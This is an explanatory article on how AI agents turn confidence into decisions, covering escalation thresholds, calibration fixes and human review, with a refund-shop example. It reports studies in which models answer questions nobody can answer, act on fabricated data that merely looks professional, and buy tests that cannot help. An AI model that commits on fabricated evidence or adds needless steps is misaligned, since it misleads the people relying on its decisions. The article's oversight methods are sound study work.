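Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because its predictions improved but it also asked for help less often. With both changes, Qwen3.5-9B still chose wrongly about one time in five, and GPT-5-mini did so about one time in eight.

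Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. For example, at 91% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4, acting has an expected cost of 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 and asking has a cost of 1, so the model should act. The training covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice every time on nearly all the tests, including those on films, which it had not trained on. Its lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with the costs in dollars.

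### The invented accuracy figure

Without the hint, the trained model's score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still wrote out the same calculation and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

A score of 84% understates the problem, because a model that always assumes 80% makes the same choice for every case at a given cost ratio.

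| Cost of an error relative to asking | Break-even threshold | Choice if the model assumes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Always act |
| 4 | 0.75 | Always act |
| 8 | 0.875 | Always ask |
| 10 | 0.90 | Always ask |
| 20 | 0.95 | Always ask |
| 50 | 0.98 | Always ask |

When an error is 50 times as bad as asking, hardly any prediction is reliable enough to act on, so a model that always asks nearly always makes the right choice. When an error is only 4 times as bad, the right choice depends much more on true accuracy, and the trained model made it only 48% to 68% of the time.

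The refund shop's cost ratio is 10, so a model that assumed it was right 80% of the time would send every request to an employee, which is safe but saves no work. If a review cost $10 instead of $4, the ratio would be 4, and the same model would decide every request itself, including kinds of request that it gets right only 60% of the time. Each decision on those would cost $16 in expected errors, compared with $10 for a review.

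This failure is hard to spot in a log, because every step after the first number is correct. The shop would be safer taking the number from its calibration record. Ordinary software could look up the record for each kind of request, give the model the lower bound, and send the request to an employee if there is no record.

Once the software has the accuracy and the costs, it can make the comparison in a line of code. The trained model can't replace a missing track record, and it is useful mainly when people describe costs in ordinary language and the costs change from task to task.

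The tests were also simpler than most of the work companies give to agents. Each question had two possible answers, the costs were fixed, and the researchers treated the recorded human decision as the truth, so escalation always led to the right answer. On a separate set of moral dilemmas about driverless cars, the six models that were tested escalated 68% to 100% of cases, with or without a hint. Something other than estimated accuracy probably affects whether they escalate these dilemmas.

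### Acting on questions that nobody can answer

Even a model with a good estimate may not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if errors had almost no consequences, even when the penalties are severe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), however, found that models' choices do vary systematically with an underlying degree of belief, but that a stated probability is only a rough guide to that belief. A model doesn't necessarily choose its action by applying the rule in its instructions to the probability it would report.

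*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) studied the gap between the probability a model gives and the action it takes. It used questions nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. A model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because no tool or analysis could settle the question. The search tool returned nothing about the future, so Aggarwal treated declining as the right choice and any answer as a "commitment".

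Twelve models faced 40 such questions with different amounts of data.

| Data shown with the question | Share of decisions that were commitments |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

Stated probabilities hardly changed. On average, they were 4.7 percentage points from 50% with no data and 7.7 points with the full panel, so a typical answer with the full panel was about 58% or 42%.

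The answers were also poor forecasts. Aggarwal scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.250. With the full panel, the models scored 0.281. When they gave a 55–65% chance that a price would rise, it rose only 35% of the time. The models mostly extended recent price movements and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so their forecasts were far from independent. Their poor score may reflect a reversal in prices during that period.

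Comparing averages would not have revealed the problem, because the average stated probability was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of cases. The models could also read this kind of panel accurately. In a related test, they made one mistake in 859 answers to questions the data could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value.

### Real and fabricated data had the same effect

The panel could have influenced the models through its contents or just through its professional appearance. To find out which, Aggarwal replaced its figures with consistent ones from an earlier date for the same asset, so that the models couldn't detect the change.

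Across 24 events, the models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full, accurate one. The rate was 38.3% when the six technical indicators were false and 36.8% when every figure was false. The 90% interval for the difference between the entirely false panel and the full, accurate one is −4.5 to +2.7 percentage points.

These averages combine very different models. Three of the twelve, all made by Anthropic, account for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the full one and 70.8% with the false indicators. Three other models nearly always committed, whatever they were shown. Four never did, although one of those gave mostly unreadable answers. The experiment shows that appearance alone can strongly affect some models, but it doesn't show that the problem is common.

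The rate also depends on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the full, accurate panels in this experiment but on none in another set of tests, while Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% in this experiment and 86.1% in the other tests. A company would need to test its agent with the displays and questions that the agent will see in use.

It is debatable whether giving a 58% chance should count as a commitment. With the full panel, 54.0% of decisions were answers, but only 7.5% were answers at least 15 percentage points from 50%. A client who reads 58% as close to a coin toss loses very little, but a trading program that buys whenever the figure is above 50% would risk money on it.

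### Why a cap on stated confidence misses this

A cap on the confidence an agent may state would hardly affect these answers, because they are already low. With a cap of 75%, an answer of 58% would pass unchanged and the agent could still act on it. The refund shop's cap works because the shop also compares the capped number with its 0.90 threshold and sends anything lower to an employee. When an agent decides for itself whether to act, nobody can be sure that it makes this comparison.

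A limit on what an agent may commit to has to control the agent's actions directly. The company's software would hold each trade, refund or forecast and release it only if past outcomes for that kind of action supported a probability of success above the break-even threshold. An action with no usable record would go to a human. The software would also have to detect less obvious commitments, such as sending a forecast to another program that trades on it.

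The company should also measure how often its agent commits when it shouldn't. It could ask the agent unanswerable questions alongside its usual displays, with some of the figures scrambled, and mix in questions that the displays do answer. Without the answerable questions, an agent could pass by refusing everything. If the agent made no commitments on 59 independent unanswerable questions, the company could be 95% confident that its true rate of committing on such questions was below about 5%.

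Better instructions can reduce the problem. When Aggarwal told models to first decide whether a question could be answered, commitments with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. A similarly long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced them only to 47.6%. Models that classified a question as unanswerable went on to answer it in only 4 of 910 cases.

Aggarwal also trained a small 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model made no commitments on the original 40 questions, even with the full panel, which rules out a true rate above about 7% on questions like those. It declined none of 48 answerable questions about future events, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, so it had not simply learned to avoid questions about the future. It also declined all 54 unanswerable questions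 about the present, such as what number a covered die was showing.

The training was less reliable when the required format left no room for reasoning. Many refusals turned into web searches that couldn't help. One model, trained on a slightly smaller set of cases, committed to an answer on all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency prices and weather, and its probabilities were on average 18.5 points away from 50%. On answerable questions in this format, models trained on the full set stated 84% confidence and were right 57% of the time. A confidence cap would have helped with this overconfidence but not with the lost refusals. A company that changes its agent's output format should test the agent again as if it were a new system.

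### Paying for a test before acting

Searching was useless for Aggarwal's questions, but agents can often gather information that helps. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied how agents decide whether such information is worth the effort of getting it. Their method estimates the relevant probabilities separately and puts them in the prompt, so the agent only has to weigh them against that effort.

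In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess immediately or check boxes first, but every check multiplies the value of the prize by a known factor. In one example, the chances are 4% for box A, 68% for B and 28% for C, and the factor is 0.2. Guessing B immediately has an expected value of 0.68, while checking any box first leaves a prize worth at most 0.2. With reasoning turned off, the model checked A, then B, and then guessed C, when the prize was worth 0.04.

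If the factor were 0.9, the agent should check B first. It would find the prize there 68% of the time, and otherwise one more check would settle which of the other boxes held it. The expected value is

0.9 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.9) ≈ 0.87.

The researchers ran 100 such problems on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and compared its choices with a reference policy that they had calculated.

| Information and reasoning | Choices matching the reference policy | Average reward |
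|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |

As in the tests with stated costs, the model needed both the numbers and the chance to reason about them.

Another task used 1,000 factual questions, many of them obscure. The model could answer from memory, which gave the right answer 22.6% of the time, or search first, which raised that to 57.8%. Searching reduced the reward for a right answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. If the full reward is 1 and searching halves it, searching has an expected value of about 0.29 (0.5 × 0.578). The agent should therefore search if its chance of being right from memory is 20%, and answer at once if it is 40%.

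The agent therefore needs an estimate of how likely its answer from memory is to be right. The model's stated confidence was off by about 62 points on average. The researchers corrected it using questions with known answers, fitting a curve in which estimated accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. This reduced the error to 2.9 points.

But the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Calibration alone may not help an agent choose which questions to look up, just as the refund software that was 80% confident about every request couldn't pick out the doubtful ones.

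### Trying the code or testing the file

In the task closest to ordinary software work, an agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could run a test that revealed one feature, such as which character separated the columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. Both options carried a penalty. File names gave clues, such as "tsv", which made tabs more likely.

A small separate model learned these clues from 1,400 files and identified each feature correctly 67% of the time on average. No model could have done much better, because the researchers had chosen the formats partly at random.

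Giving these estimates to an untrained agent raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward, the average was 0.259 for an agent trained without the estimates and 0.268 for one trained with them.

The agent trained without the estimates always ran a test before trying its code, even when the penalty for an attempt was smaller than the penalty for a test. The agent with the estimates sometimes tried the code first, and it earned significantly more when the penalty for an attempt was no larger than for a test. When the penalty for an attempt was two or four times as large, the two agents' earnings did not differ significantly, probably because testing first was usually the right choice.

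The researchers then made the estimates worse.

| Estimates given to the agent | Accuracy of the estimates | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from file names | 67% | 0.269 |
| Partly scrambled | 52% | 0.251 |
| Equal chances for every option | 46% | 0.251 |
| 95% confidence in a wrong option | 33% | 0.203 |

The agent trained without any estimates earned 0.259, so poor estimates were slightly worse than none. Confident errors did much more damage than treating every format as equally likely, which supports limiting confidence when there is no track record to justify it.

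The method depends on a track record. The corrected confidence came from questions with known answers, and the file estimates came from 1,400 examples of the same task. An agent in a new setting would have neither. Ding and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model, on short tasks with stated costs, and they note that longer tasks may require stronger reasoning.

### Buying tests that cannot help

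Supplying probabilities doesn't always improve decisions, even in newer models. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with unreliable partners. At each of three stages, a model chose whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take some other precaution. The prompts gave all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice.

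GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. GPT-6 Luna, from the same developer, did so in 74.7%, and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%.

Most of the models bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios where the best first step was to skip testing, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all models, 61 could not have improved any later decision, whatever the result. In another scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected later costs by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it.

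Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected immediate cost (1.837) than following the better adviser alone (1.860). But if the model reserves both, it learns only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which reduces the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Sonnet made the better long-term choice once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

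Chu and Huang gave the models exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones on decisions it had got right without the probabilities. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes and made five new ones. A company that adds probabilities to an agent's prompt should therefore check for new errors as well as the ones it hoped to fix.

### How much a bad estimate can cost

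In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves a limit on how much an agent can lose by misjudging its chance of success. The proof is about a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, but it also applies to the refund shop.

When a wrong estimate puts a request on the wrong side of the break-even threshold, the loss is $40 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. That distance can't be greater than the distance between the true probability and the estimate. Averaging over all requests gives

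extra cost per request ≤ $40 × average error in the estimated probability.

An average error of five points can therefore cost the shop at most $2 per request.

The error is the gap between the estimate and the best probability that the available information supports, so good calibration alone doesn't make it small. In the earlier example of late parcels and damaged goods, the software's 90% confidence was perfectly calibrated but still eight percentage points off in both groups. The bound on the loss was $3.20 per request, and the actual loss was $1.60. Shaikh recommends judging estimates mainly by their Brier score, which also penalises this kind of error.

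The bound holds only if the agent uses the break-even threshold. Suppose it acts above 0.60 when the right threshold is 0.90. If it estimates 0.61 for a request whose true probability is 0.59, it acts at an expected cost of $16.40 instead of paying $4 for a review. An error of only two percentage points in the estimate then comes with an extra cost of $12.40. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B had even lower implied thresholds, so correcting their confidence would help little without also correcting how they used it.

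Confident mistakes are especially harmful because they also stop an agent from asking for help. Shaikh simulated this by making up to 30% of the agent's failures look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, while the share of tasks the agent escalated fell from 47% to 37%.

Shaikh also tested a small coding model that could ask a larger one for help. The larger model solved 80.9% of all 257 tasks but only 54 (56%) of the 97 that the small model had failed. An agent that assumed help would work 80.9% of the time would therefore ask for it too often.

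### A separate confidence for each action

When an agent can test as well as act or ask, one confidence number may not be enough. Suppose the refund software is 70% confident about each of two refund requests. For a broken lamp, asking for a photograph would cost $1 and raise the software's accuracy to 98%, giving an expected total cost of $1.80. For a parcel that may have been stolen from a doorstep, a photograph wouldn't help, so the best choice is a $4 review. A rule based only on the 70% would treat both requests the same way.

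*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) proves this limitation and proposes calibrating confidence separately for each action. The system can accept its current answer, return a more conservative one or compute for longer. For each option, it estimates the chance of eventual success and subtracts a penalty for the computing time used.

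More work can also make an answer worse. Suppose a draft has an 80% chance of being right, and another round of revision would fix 30% of wrong drafts but spoil 10% of right ones. By Liang and Kawaguchi's formula, revision would lower the chance of success to 78%, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it took no extra time or compute.

On mathematics problems, their system used 30% less computing than the best fixed rule they had selected, and its average score after subtracting costs rose from 0.707 to 0.715. On reasoning problems that allowed revisions, it used 16% less and the score rose from 0.668 to 0.673. Giving each action its own confidence formula, instead of one shared formula, raised the score by 0.004 on the mathematics problems and 0.006 on the reasoning problems.

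The method requires outcomes for each action. The refund shop can check whether the software's decision was right, but it can't learn how much photographs help unless it asks for some, including in cases where the software was ready to decide. Liang and Kawaguchi ran all the options on their training problems and estimate that the savings would repay the cost of doing so after roughly 3,000 to 20,000 queries. A shop that changed its model or prompts before then would have to fit and calibrate the system again.

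## Decision models of 2026 and the labels needed to trust their probabilities

People usually have to gauge a language model agent's confidence from its written statements or its actions. In autumn 2026, several developers released models that return a probability for each option and write no text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) compares them to quick, intuitive judgement. They can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model that writes out its answer typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much.

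TypeSafe AI announced one of these models, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Jev handles three types of question: for "Choice" it picks from a list of options, for "Score" it places something on a scale, and for "Noul" it estimates whether a statement is true. The refund shop could send Jev a request with the options "pay" and "refuse", get back 0.93 and 0.07, and use ordinary code to compare the 0.93 with the shop's threshold.

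Open language models can do the same job. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) label the options A, B, C and so on, take the score the model gives each letter as the next word, and convert the scores into probabilities. Reordering the options changed the top answer of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 37.5% of test decisions, so they average the results over several orders.

TypeSafe says Jev's probabilities are calibrated. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, points out that the company's launch post uses larger models' predictions as its reference and gives no calibration figures. Agreement with a larger model is weak evidence of calibration, since both models can be wrong about the same case.

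### Large differences on one test

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested 18 systems on the same set of decisions, in which they had to choose an agent's next action in text games, customer service, web browsing and coding.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each system's answers into 15 bands by confidence. They took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then averaged the gaps, weighting each gap by the band's share of the answers. A band with 40% of the answers, 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy adds two percentage points to the weighted average.

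The average gap ranged from 2.6% for Cygnet, which reads its probabilities from an open Google model, to 26.6% for Vega-27B. Jev's was 6.8%. The range excludes two systems that got fewer than 17% of decisions right, and a reasoning model that gives its probabilities in words.

Vega-27B was heavily underconfident, with average confidence of 51% and accuracy of 78%. Gemma-4-31B was overconfident, with 98% confidence and 79% accuracy, although it was the most accurate of the fast systems on the main test. If it performed the same on refunds, a shop with a threshold of 0.90 would let it decide nearly every request and lose about $8.40 per request to errors, while a review costs $4.

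Good calibration lets a system save effort by repeating only the requests it is unsure about. On invented tasks with explicit rules, Jev chose the right action 79.1% of the time. Li and colleagues then asked it again whenever its confidence was below 0.7, and included its earlier answers about the facts of the case in the new request. Accuracy rose to 93.2%, and only 38% of cases needed a second request. The same rule would hardly ever have triggered a second request with Gemma, because its confidence was rarely below 0.7.

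### The same system on different tasks

Jev's figure of 6.8% doesn't apply to other tasks. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev extract facts from Texas police crash reports and compared the results with human labels. The average gap was 2.3 points, and the probabilities were too close to 50%.

Islam, an engineer at the company Verne, found the opposite fault, overconfidence, when Jev sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Its average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy was 79.5%. Answers given with 100% confidence were right 97.5% of the time, but those given with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time. One company ran this test on one public dataset, so the result is tentative until others confirm it.

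The type of question matters too. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev on 92 problems with a known probability, such as the chance of drawing a "zor" from 800 zors and 200 nifs, asking each one as all three types of question.

| Measured by | Task | Jev's average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rafe and Das | Facts in crash reports | 2.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | An agent's next action | 6.8 points |
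| Islam | Sorting bank messages | 8.6 points |
| Porcedda | Known probabilities, asked as Noul | 8.2 points |
| Porcedda | Known probabilities, asked as Score | 11.4 points |
| Porcedda | Known probabilities, asked as Choice | 23.6 points |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because Porcedda measured the distance from the true probability and the others compared confidence with outcomes. But the last three rows come from the same problems. A shop that changed its question from "Is this refund due?" to "Choose pay or refuse" could get a different probability for the same request.

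In its developer's own tests, Beveridge, another family of decision models, shows similar variation in how closely confidence matches accuracy. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) reports that the smaller model's average gap between the two was 2.4 points on product reviews and 17.0 on a public set of mixed decisions, where it was underconfident. The larger model was overconfident about customer-support messages, a subject outside its training. It gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 88.3% of those were right.

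### Correcting the probabilities

The shop therefore needs labels from its own requests, and it can collect a few dozen in shadow mode. Temperature scaling then adjusts the model's probabilities to fit those labels, using a single number, *T*.

The model gives each option *k* a raw score *z*ₖ. The corrected probability is

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature *T* of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature moves them closer together, which corrects overconfidence, and a lower one moves them apart. With two options, the correction divides the logarithm of the odds by *T*.

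To choose *T*, the shop tries a range of values. For each value, it takes the corrected probability of the right answer to every labelled request and adds up the logarithms. The best *T* is the one with the highest total. Suppose the model reported 0.97 on all 50 labelled requests and got 45 right. The best temperature turns 0.97 into 0.90:

*T* = ln(0.97/0.03) / ln(0.90/0.10) = 3.48/2.20 ≈ 1.58.

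The same temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.95 and one of 0.80 to 0.71. The sample doesn't support either adjusted figure, because every label came from a request where the model's confidence was 0.97. The figures are right only if the model overstates its confidence in the same way at every confidence level.

The corrected 0.90 is also just a best estimate. With five errors in 50, the lower bound on accuracy is about 0.80, so the shop still shouldn't let the model act at a threshold of 0.90.

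Temperature scaling often works well. Ding, Yang and Liu found that it cut Qwen3.5-27B's average gap from 11.5 points to 2.4. Rafe and Das used a similar method that also adds a constant, and it reduced Jev's gap from 2.3 points to 0.7 on crash reports they had not used to fit the correction. For a collection of five million reports, they needed a few thousand human judgements, which took each person about 3.4 hours. However, they could fit separate corrections for only the 11 facts that appeared at least 20 times in the labels. A shop would likewise have too few labels to fit a separate correction for a rare type of fraud.

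Islam reports that 50 labels cut Jev's typical gap on bank messages from 9.2 points to 5.9, and that 400 labels cut it only to 5.8. If others confirm this, a smaller sample is enough to find the temperature, and most of the remaining error comes from correcting the whole scale with one number.

Adjusting the temperature can't fix some errors. With two options, it never changes how requests rank, so it can't help the shop separate easy requests from hard ones. It also can't change a reported probability of exactly 0 or 1. In Islam's test, Jev gave the correct category a probability of 0 for 6.2% of the messages.

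A temperature is fitted to one way of running a model, so a company that lets its model reason for longer has to fit it again. When Ding, Yang and Liu let Qwen3.5-27B reason before answering, its raw confidence grew faster than its accuracy. The best temperature was 1.61 with no reasoning and 4.07 after a full chain of reasoning.

### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

A developer can also measure what share of decisions a model could take over at a given accuracy. Jothi ranked answers to 10,238 questions by confidence and measured how far down the list accuracy stayed at 95% or above. The smaller Beveridge model could take over 76% of the decisions and Jev 59%. Five general language models could take over none, because each gave its highest confidence to a large block of answers, fewer than 95% of which were right.

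Those shares use the outcomes of the same answers that set the cut-off. On new requests, accuracy above that cut-off could easily be below 95%. Learn-then-Test, a method that statisticians proposed in 2021, builds in a margin for chance. Ding, Yang and Liu apply it as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among the decisions the model makes alone, such as 5%, and how sure to be of meeting it, such as 95%.
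2. List possible confidence thresholds from strictest to loosest.
3. Skip any threshold that accepts too few labelled cases to pass even without an error.
4. At the next threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate the highest error rate that is still compatible with those counts.
5. If that rate is within the target, move to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

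Suppose the refund shop has labelled 400 requests and gets these results.

| Confidence threshold | Requests accepted | Errors | Highest compatible error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 45 | 0 | 6.4% | Skipped, too few |
| 0.97 | 70 | 0 | 4.2% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 130 | 2 | 4.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 6 | 5.8% | Fail, stop |

The shop lets the model act at 0.95 or above. At a threshold of 0.90, only 3% of accepted requests were wrong, but the threshold still fails because a model with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

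Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The shop can end up with an error rate above the target only if the strictest threshold whose true error rate is too high passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The method works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as higher confidence tends to mean fewer errors. Calibration matters for cost calculations such as the break-even rule, because they use the probability itself. A shop that wants both calibrated probabilities and a tested threshold should fit the temperature on one part of its sample and test thresholds on the rest.

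The shop should base its error target on its costs. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would have added 70 accepted requests, including four errors. Those errors would have cost $160, while reviewing all 70 requests would have cost $280, so a 5% target is stricter than the shop's prices require. A target can also be too loose, because it applies to the average of all accepted requests. Even when that average is low, requests near the threshold can contain enough errors that reviewing them would be cheaper.

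### How many labels this takes

The smallest sample that can pass has no errors, so the zero-error lower bound determines its size. A 5% error target requires 59 accepted cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and a 1% target requires 299.

Only accepted cases count, so the labelled sample has to be much larger than the number of accepted cases needed. At the 5% target, the method let Qwen3.5-27B answer 24.5% of test decisions on its own. At that rate, a sample would need about 240 labelled cases to contain 59 accepted ones. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, was the only one of four models to pass at the 1% target, where it answered 6.9% of decisions. At that rate, a sample would need about 4,300 labelled cases to contain 299 accepted ones.

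Near-duplicates count as one case, because the model will probably get every request about the same faulty kettle right or every one wrong. Ding, Yang and Liu therefore count distinct groups instead of decisions, and scale the errors to match. Suppose the model accepts 120 requests from 60 groups and gets three wrong. Its 2.5% error rate would mean 1.5 errors in 60 groups, which they round up to two. The highest error rate compatible with this result is then about 10%, compared with 6.3% if all 120 requests counted separately. This method loses some information when requests in a group differ, but counting copies as new evidence would be worse.

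| Model | Answered alone at a 5% target | Error rate | Answered alone at a 10% target | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.5% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.5% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.2% | 4.2% | 37.6% | 10.5% |

In the test on 8,359 new decisions, one result missed its target, with an error rate of 10.5% against a limit of 10%. Each guarantee has a 5% chance of failing, and a miss this small could be chance. The 9-billion-parameter model got 54% of the decisions right, but even its most confident answers contained too many errors for any threshold to meet the 5% error target, so that guarantee covered none of its decisions.

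In these tests, the same model handled the remaining decisions with time to reason. Low confidence predicted well that the quick answer was wrong, but it was a poor guide to whether reasoning would help. Under the researchers' main rule for when to reason, the model reasoned about 97.8% of chess puzzles, which raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%. A shop should check that escalating cases improves the answers to them.

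The guarantee holds only for new cases from the same source as the labels. Ding, Yang and Liu don't expect their thresholds to work in other fields, and say each user needs labelled decisions from their own field.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

Before those labels arrive, a shop may have only a range for the probability. Porcedda proposes such a range for Jev's Choice answers, which were much less accurate than its other types of answer. They behave as if the model assigned weights to "true", "false" and "uncertain", then dropped the uncertain weight and rescaled the other two. In one example the weights are 0.400, 0.233 and 0.367, so Jev would report the probability of "true" as 0.400/(0.400 + 0.233), or 0.632.

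If the uncertain part could belong to either side, the probability of "true" lies between 0.400 and 0.767. Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and deferring to a human carries a loss of 45. Acting as if the statement is true has its largest expected loss, 100 × 0.600 = 60, when the probability is 0.400. Acting as if it is false has its largest expected loss, 76.7, when the probability is 0.767. The loss from deferring is 45 in either case, so a system that minimizes its worst-case loss defers.

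| Probability used | Act as if true | Act as if false | Defer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, 0.632 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Act as if true |
| Corrected, 0.400 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Act as if false |
| Range, 0.400 to 0.767 | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The same answer from Jev thus leads to three different actions. Under worst-case reasoning, a system may act only if the less favourable end of the range is past the break-even threshold. The refund shop does something similar when it compares a lower bound with 0.90.

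The rule can be too cautious because it assigns a different probability to each action, although only one of those probabilities can be correct. If every value in the range were equally likely, the average would be about 0.58, and acting as if the statement is true would have an expected loss of 41.7, less than the 45 for deferring.

Another approach compares the most each choice could lose relative to the best choice in hindsight. Acting as if the statement is true loses at most 20 more than the best choice. This happens when the probability is 0.400 and acting as if the statement is false would have meant a loss of 40. Deferring loses at most 21.7 more, when the probability is 0.767 and acting as if the statement is true would have meant a loss of 23.3. By this standard the system should act as if the statement is true, by a narrow margin of 1.7.

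Worst-case reasoning also favours options whose risks nobody has counted. The figure of 45 for deferring is right only if the human decides correctly. If reviewers could be wrong in up to 20% of such cases, the loss from deferring could be as much as 65, and the system would do better to act as if the statement is true.

If the range is very wide, the system defers every time and the rule is useless. The range in this example is an estimate from a formula that Porcedda fitted to 92 artificial problems. He does not claim to have shown that Jev has a hidden third answer.

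Worst-case deferral still makes sense for a new system, or where a mistake is irreversible. If the formula is wrong, it may be wrong in the same direction for thousands of requests, in which case the losses won't average out. It is harder to justify as a permanent rule, because each deferral also produces a human answer that can be used to check Jev's probabilities. If employees decide 200 requests to which Jev gave 0.632 and find that the statement was true in 120, the shop can use a probability of about 0.6 and stop using the range.

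### Learning from human answers

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at MIT and NVIDIA that uses each human answer in this way. The system compares past human answers with the AI's predictions and learns where the two tend to differ. It then corrects the prediction and confidence for each new case, giving more weight to similar past cases. For example, if a self-driving car has misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, the system lowers its confidence in the car's judgement at similar junctions.

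The system passes a new case to a human if the corrected confidence is below a threshold, which it continually adjusts to keep errors within a set limit. It may also pass on a case because the human's answer would be informative. Either way, the human's answer becomes the final decision.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on driving, hate speech, robot safety and workplace hazards. It needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the alternatives. On videos of workplace hazards, with errors limited to 5%, it sent 21.7% of cases to a human, compared with 57.1% for a method that set a threshold on the AI's original confidence.

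The 5% error limit here covers all cases, including those that a human decides, which the researchers count as error-free. If humans decide 21.7% of cases, the AI can be wrong on up to 6.4% of the rest. If they decide 57.1%, it can be wrong on up to 11.7%. Learn-then-Test's 5% limit is stricter because it applies only to the decisions the model makes alone.

### Outcomes that only escalated cases have

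Human answers come mostly from cases the system escalated, which are not typical. Suppose the refund software decides 800 of 1,000 requests and sends the 200 least certain to employees, who find that it would have been wrong on 60. That 30% error rate is a poor guide to the error rate on the other 800. More dangerously, if the software starts making confident mistakes, employees won't see them because those requests aren't escalated.

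The shop can fix this by sending a random sample of the confident requests for review. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being picked, and employees review 40 of the 800 and find two errors. Each of the 40 stands for 20 requests, so the two errors stand for 40. Adding the 60 errors from the escalated requests gives about 100 errors in 1,000, or 10%. A simple count of all the reviewed requests would give 62 errors in 240, or 26%.

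The weights work only if every request has some chance of review and the shop knows that chance. Careful Judge therefore uses a separate rule to choose informative cases and records the probability of picking each one. When a case goes to a human only because of low confidence, the human's answer decides that case immediately, but the system does not learn from it until its next full update.

Weighting doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. Two errors in 40 reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to 15% among the confident requests, and narrowing that range would take more random reviews. The 40 reviews cost $160, at $4 each.

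Careful Judge also assumes that the human answer is correct and that new cases keep coming from the same source. Either assumption may fail in a shop. In the experiments, the dataset's own label served as the human answer.

### When users change

That second assumption fails when customers start to behave differently. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied this case using 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how many stars each user would give a film and withheld the predictions it was least confident about. Its confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had for the user or the film.

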